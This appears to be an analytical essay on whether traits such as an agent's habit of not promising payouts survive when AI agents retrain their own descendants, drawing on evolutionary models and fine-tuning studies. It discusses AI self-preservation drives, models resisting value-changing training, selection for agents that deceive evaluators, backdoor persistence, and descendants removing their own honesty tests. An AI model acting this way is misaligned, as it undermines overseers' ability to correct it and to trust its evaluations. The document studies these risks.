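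Each child in this experiment learns the text by training, like the descendants in the other experiments, and inherits no weights file from its parent. Unlike those descendants, it trains on nothing else and continues until it has memorized the text. A misspelling is also either copied or not, whereas a habit such as avoiding promises can weaken.

Even copied text changes over time if selection doesn't maintain it. Hintze followed one lineage whose program contained 100 general-knowledge questions and answers as comments. After 300 generations, 26 had changed, so each had about a 99.9% chance of staying unchanged through a generation. The model could still answer 84 of the questions.

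In a larger experiment, Hintze used a version of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 that had learned to write a replication program. Its child started from random weights and trained on up to about two billion tokens of the parent's text, with regular practice at writing the program. The child learned to write the program, and most of its copies worked. On tests of knowledge and ability, however, it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. The program was a short text that the child practised repeatedly, while the parent's knowledge was spread over a vast number of possible outputs, many of them rare.

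In another experiment, a program copied the weights themselves and made small random changes to them. At the highest rate of change, most of the 100 populations died out because the changes accumulated until the models could no longer write a working program. Twelve populations survived by evolving a program that skipped the random changes. From then on they made exact copies, which preserved every trait but ended their evolution.

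Hintze discusses copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy, which is how the letter-writer made the bookkeeper, but does not test it. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the payout habit would survive. An agent could still borrow the method by writing down the habits it values most and training every descendant to follow the list. The list might last for hundreds of generations, even if each descendant had to relearn the habits.

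### Family trees of published models

Lineages of fine-tuned models already exist on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected records of 1.86 million models, many of which name the model they came from. A model and its parent had different licences in 15% of pairs and different task labels in 23%. Languages often changed too, usually from a long list to English alone.

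Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned siblings had more similar records than parents and children did. If every child changed at random, siblings should differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have its own set of changes. They conclude that many of the changes go in the same direction. If fine-tuning changed behaviour in this way, it would be an example of the developmental bias that Godfrey-Smith's condition for selection excludes. A whole generation could then lose the same trait at once, regardless of which parents had it.

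But licences, languages and task labels don't show how a model behaves. A developer can change a licence without touching the weights, and a model listed as English-only may still write good French. Siblings' records may also be similar because the same software produced them. About 30% of the derived models' description pages say they were generated automatically. A better test would be to download parent and child models and ask them the same questions.

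The family trees may not contain many long chains to test. IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 members over five generations. The original model had 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned, and only two of the 18 had children of their own.

Ogawa and colleagues trained their own family trees of models, so they knew how each model had been trained. Much of what lasted from earlier training was a memory of particular examples, so their success in identifying parents does not necessarily mean that earlier training left a lasting improvement. They tested whether models still predicted answers for an ancestor's task better than the original model did. The models did better in 22 of 24 cases when tested on the ancestor's actual training examples, but in only 11 of the 24 when tested on new examples of the same task, about what chance would produce.

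In nearly all these cases, only one round of training came after the ancestor's. The test is crude, since even models that had just trained on a task predicted new examples of it better than the original model did in only 25 of 32 cases. Still, it suggests that a descendant can fit its ancestor's old letters unusually well without being any better at writing new ones.

The weights contain a clearer record of descent. Ogawa and colleagues linked the models whose weights were closest together and recovered every parent-child connection in all 25 trees, but this method did not identify which model in each pair was the parent. The trees were only two or three fine-tunes deep. Closeness in weights also doesn't show whether a descendant behaves like its ancestor.

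### Many unrelated jobs in a row

A general-purpose agent might train its descendants for bookkeeping, then translation, then programming, each time starting from the latest weights. A brief search found no experiment that tracked one trait as the same model went through many rounds of fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

Backdoor tests come close to following a trait over many generations, but they usually stop early. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), for example, trains models with a backdoor in two later stages, first on harmless data for the task that contained the backdoor and then on programming and mathematics. Two stages are too few to show whether the risk of losing a trait rises or falls with time.

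Studies of longer training sequences have mostly measured skills. In the longest one covered here, Hu and colleagues used RL on 30 similar robot tasks in sequence. Forgetting stayed below 2% in their main tests, and adding methods designed to prevent it often made performance worse.

*ACLArena* (2026) tracked the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through RL in four different domains. The weight changes from each domain were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities between −0.004 and 0.004. Later training therefore did not simply reverse the earlier changes, but it could still have damaged earlier behaviour, because the loss on an old task may curve sharply in the new direction.

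The other evidence on whether losses slow down is mixed. The owl preference seemed to fade more slowly in later generations, but they all trained on the same kind of number sequence. In the backdoor experiments by Zhan and colleagues, repeating old examples did little further damage to the behaviour, while new examples nearly removed it. A lineage that keeps taking on new tasks might therefore risk losing its traits each time, even if they have survived many earlier rounds.

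How long the payout habit lasts could depend heavily on whether the risk of losing it falls with each job. Suppose 80% of lineages keep it through their first unrelated job. If every later job is equally risky, 11% will still have it after ten jobs. If the risk halves with each job, 65% will. If a generation takes ten jobs, agents with the habit would have to reproduce more than nine times as fast as other agents to keep it from dying out in the first case, but only about 1.5 times as fast in the second.

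A fairly small experiment could distinguish these cases. Researchers could give 20 copies of the letter-writer ten unrelated jobs each and test the payout habit after every job. About two copies should still have the habit at the end if the risk of losing it stays constant, and about 13 if that risk halves with each job. Each copy would need to do the jobs in a different order, because otherwise one especially destructive job near the start could make the later ones look safe.

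## What agents that control their own retraining would preserve

If the letter-writer controls the retraining, it can test each new bookkeeper for the payout habit and reject any that have lost it. To do this, it must be good at fine-tuning and check what the training has removed. AI agents became much better at fine-tuning during 2026, but most tests of this skill give them no reason to check what training has removed.

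### How well agents fine-tune other models

*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gives an agent a pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own fine-tuned versions. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% on this benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 44.8% for the developer's fine-tuned version.

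In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, the harder task of making the same Qwen model good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step action. After 104 hours and about $12,000, the model's average score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's standard fine-tuned version. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

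The agents could notice some losses, because each full evaluation gave them six separate scores. But their goal was to raise the average, so they could accept a loss in one ability for a larger gain in another. One agent exaggerated the difference between a merged model and the original, which improved the model's logic but reduced its knowledge somewhat. Neither set of tests measured a habit such as declining to promise payouts. The agents also caught many problems with the format and length of their training data, but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct.

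Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, tested agents that fine-tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters for customers, a position closer to the letter-writer's. In 38 deliveries, four frontier agents never handed over a model that had failed to learn the customer's task. But the test compared the new model with the original only on that task, so a bookkeeping model that was good at accounts would pass even if it had started promising payouts to everyone.

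Checking for losses is fairly easy in principle. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that revise themselves, retests revised agents on tasks they have already seen, because an agent's overall score can rise even when it can no longer do some old tasks. Finding the cause of a loss can take more work. In one case, an agent suddenly failed many tasks because of an error in the order of its messages, and it still couldn't do one task after the error had gone.

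Agents may not start testing for lost traits by themselves. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 attempts by frontier agents to fine-tune models. The agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next, and their default strategy depended on the agent, not the task. If the first agent in a lineage doesn't test for lost traits, its descendants may therefore never start. A single instruction partway through could improve results by up to 17.44 points over the agent's own plan, so agents can carry out better strategies than the ones they choose. Developers could also train better habits into them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes many practice tasks for teaching models to fine-tune others, and what those models learn to check will probably depend on what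 the tasks reward.

### Harris's tree of designs

Selection might favour lineages whose traits last, even if agents never choose to keep their traits. Harris models a population of programs that design their own successors. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors get, which is the program's fitness. The possible designs form an endless branching tree in which no path returns to an earlier point, because even an exact copy counts as a new point one generation later.

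Harris calls a trait heritable only if every successor that a carrier could possibly design also has it. This is much stricter than Lewontin's condition that offspring tend to resemble their parents, since a habit that reaches 95% of descendants doesn't qualify. The most important traits that do qualify are memberships in a lineage. For example, any descendant of the letter-writer's descendants is also a descendant of the letter-writer, even if it promises payouts.

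To measure a lineage's long-run success, Harris uses the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

The exponent is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. Suppose one letter-writer leaves three offspring, but retraining damages its line so that every later agent leaves only 0.9 on average, giving the line an exponent of 0.9. A line in which every agent leaves 1.1 offspring will overtake it after about six generations. The exponent already accounts for a program's most successful future branches, so a child's exponent can be equal to or lower than its parent's, but never higher.

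In the basic model, fitness need not increase. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program can design only one successor, which is less fit than itself, so selection has no fitter alternative to favour.

The outlook improves if programs can preserve their fitness. If every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. This guarantee is weak, since with η = 0.1 and a highest fitness of 2, the floor is only 0.2. Harris gets a much stronger result by assuming that every program has at least a probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only further locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then rises to the highest reachable value.

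Locked copies also take over the population. Suppose retraining no longer improves an agent's fitness, every agent leaves two offspring, and 10% of an unlocked agent's offspring are locked. After 20 generations, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the population still retrains. Exact copying also prevailed in Hintze's twelve surviving populations. Selection can therefore preserve all of an agent's traits, including useless ones.

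This result depends on locked copies staying as fit as they were, which is unlikely in a changing market. The model also leaves out communication between programs, merging, and partial reuse of older systems. Harris's tree can't represent a model with several parents, but Zhou and colleagues' agents copied one another's methods and averaged one another's models. Of the 32 models they evaluated after hour 84, 28 included training by all four agents.

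Because people allocate the resources, selection preserves traits that persuade them. Harris considers a case where an agent's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values. Allocating resources by objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, though agents might still exploit flaws in the tests.

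### Survival of the flattest

Selection can favour durability even without locked copies, because a broad fitness peak can beat a taller, narrower one.

Harris calculates the size of this effect in a biological model. Individuals vary in d independent ways, and their fitness falls away from a peak value f_max along a bell curve of width s. Each offspring differs from its parent by a random amount, with standard deviation σ in each direction. In the long run, the group around the peak multiplies in each generation by

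f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

The factor after f_max shows how much imperfect inheritance reduces growth. Suppose retraining randomly changes the caution and warmth of an agent's letters. One style leaves two offspring per agent at its best, but it works only if both traits are close to ideal (σ = s, so ν = 1). The factor is then 0.38, so the group shrinks to 0.76 of its size each generation and dies out. Another style leaves only 1.4 offspring per agent at its best but tolerates changes five times as large (ν = 0.04). Its group grows by a factor of 1.15 each generation and spreads. If copying were exact, the first style would easily outgrow the second.

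A blunt habit of never promising payouts might therefore outlast a fine judgement about which customers to reassure, even if the finer judgement brings in more work. But the formula assumes that changes are random and equally likely in either direction, which is why Harris doesn't apply it to self-designing AI. It may be a reasonable guide to the side effects of training on accounts, which doesn't target the payout habit, but it would be a poor guide to training as a sales agent, which consistently pushes the habit in one direction.

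### Whether learning makes durable traits unnecessary

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason to think that durable traits matter less than these models suggest. In its model, agents choose between two actions, and the optimal share choosing the first suddenly rises from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new mix. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by deviating from the new optimum, and how many generations pass before that loss falls by 99%.

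In the case called Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the rare, well-adapted lineage spreads, which takes about 145 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned, which reduces the time to 22 generations. Under agent-directed evolution, agents try out variants of themselves before learning and keep the best, which takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. The rarer the well-adapted lineage is at first, the longer Darwinian evolution takes. The other two times hardly change, so a population of fast learners doesn't need to wait for a rare, durable trait to spread.

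But learned improvements must also last. In the Lamarckian version, each generation closes a share λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the ideal. λ combines how much an agent learns with how faithfully it passes the improvement on. Learning is faster than selection in the long run if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the initial growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. In Lo and Zhao's example Δ is 0.081, so λ must be above 0.078. If agents learn enough to close 20% of the gap and pass on half of that improvement, λ is 0.10 and learning wins. If they pass on only a third, λ is 0.067 and selection is faster in the long run.

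The model also overstates the benefit of learning, because it assumes that a lineage never loses progress it has already passed on. If each generation closes 10% of the gap to the ideal behaviour, but unrelated retraining then removes 10% of all the progress so far, the lineage never gets more than 47% of the way. About 27% of its original growth loss becomes permanent, so a rival that keeps the ideal behaviour would slowly replace it. Fast learning can make up for poor retention only if agents relearn what they lose before they need it.

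Durability also matters when agents learn the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao prove that if a flawed test guides the search, agents approach whatever behaviour the test rewards, and trying more variants gets them there faster. The population recovers only because the well-adapted lineage has kept the right behaviour throughout. If the ideal is 60% and the test rewards 55%, that lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one agent in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

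### Wild selection or breeding

These models don't show what kind of selection AI agents will face. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents and compares dangerous ones to an invasive species. On this view, agents can be dangerous without pursuing a single goal to the extreme, and an extreme pursuit of power could even reduce their fitness.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems whose components and learning rules can evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller said that biological evolution suggests such systems would be particularly hard to control.

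Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection but doubt that it will produce selfish AI. They compare it to the domestication of animals. Breeders made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, so selection worked against selfishness. Commercial competition needn't favour danger either, since airlines became safer partly because passengers wanted safe flights. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems for aggression.

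They also argue that natural selection has less influence when designers make large changes at once or borrow ideas across lineages. Agents intelligent enough to control their own reproduction would probably plan their evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), Boudry argues that this is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest.

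If retraining keeps removing traits, selfishness can't build up, but neither can the obedience that a breeder selects for. If people choose obedient agents and let them retrain their own descendants, obedience has to survive every round of retraining. Borrowing across lineages leaves selection less variation to act on, as the similar models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggest, but it could also return a trait to a lineage that had lost it.

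### Four policies for an agent

An agent that plans its lineage could copy itself unchanged, retrain copies and discard the parent, retrain them with protection, or retrain them and keep the parent in storage. The table compares these policies for the payout habit. It assumes that each generation has one round of training, that 80% of descendants keep the habit in an ordinary round and 95% in a protected one, and that losses are independent. In the last row, the agent tests each child and, if the child has lost the habit, trains another from the stored parent, making at most three attempts.

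| Policy | Chance that a line still has the habit after ten generations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy unchanged | 100% | The agent learns no new jobs |
| Retrain and discard the parent | 11% | The agent can't go back after a loss |
| Retrain with protection | 60% | Protection may miss traits that nobody measured |
| Retrain and keep the parent | 92% | The agent needs storage, tests and extra training runs |

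An agent does best by copying itself unchanged while the market stays the same. Retraining and discarding the parent puts old traits at the greatest risk. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that repeated self-updates gradually degrade earlier abilities, and that this can happen in an agent's memory, skills and working procedures as well as its weights. Storing traits outside the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that they last if the agent also rewrites those records.

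Protecting an earlier skill during later training helps but can fail. In *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization* (2026), models trained first on mathematics and then on using software tools got worse at mathematics under all four training methods. A penalty on changes to the models' internal representations reduced the decline for three methods but slightly increased it for the fourth, from 3.05 points to 3.39.

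Old copies of a model can preserve abilities that the newest one lacks. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching for information, and saved 100 copies, one every five steps. Even the best copy failed on some questions that at least one other copy had answered correctly, and this gap widened as training continued. Some of the gap is probably luck, because a question counts as solved if just one of the 100 copies happens to answer it correctly.

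Stored parents are most useful if the agent tests for losses and tries again. If each attempt has an 80% chance of keeping the habit, up to three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time and take 1.24 training runs on average. If agents with the habit reproduce 20% faster than others, the habit would die out at a transmission rate of 80%, but at 99.2% it would settle at about 95% of the population. This ignores the resources used by the extra runs. Trying again won't help if the new job directly opposes the habit, because every attempt will tend to lose it.

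Agents may also delete the copies they would need. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agents' most frequent commands included deleting saved models to free disk space. An agent could use less storage by keeping only parents whose descendants had changed jobs. It could also combine the policies by copying itself unchanged for existing work and retraining only for new work.

### The motive to preserve goals

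An agent might follow one of these policies because it wants its goals to last. If the letter-writer's goal is to prevent customers from being misled, descendants with a different goal will probably do less to achieve it, so the letter-writer has a reason to test them for honesty about payouts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, used the same reasoning to predict "a strong drive toward self-preservation" in AIs unless people build them otherwise. In Quillette, Boudry objects that such arguments rely on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. In some laboratory tests, language models have resisted training that would change their values.

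This motive would protect only traits that matter to the agent's goals. The letter-writer might check that retraining keeps it honest about payouts but ignore changes in sentence length. If it avoids promising payouts only because its employer wants it to, it might deliberately drop the habit when a new employer wants something else.

Retraining can also weaken the motive itself. If the bookkeeper cares less about misleading customers than the letter-writer did, it has less reason to test its own descendants for honesty, which makes further loss more likely. The letter-writer could reduce this risk by building the test into the training program, so that it runs regardless of what the bookkeeper cares about. But a bookkeeper with permission to edit that program could still remove the test.
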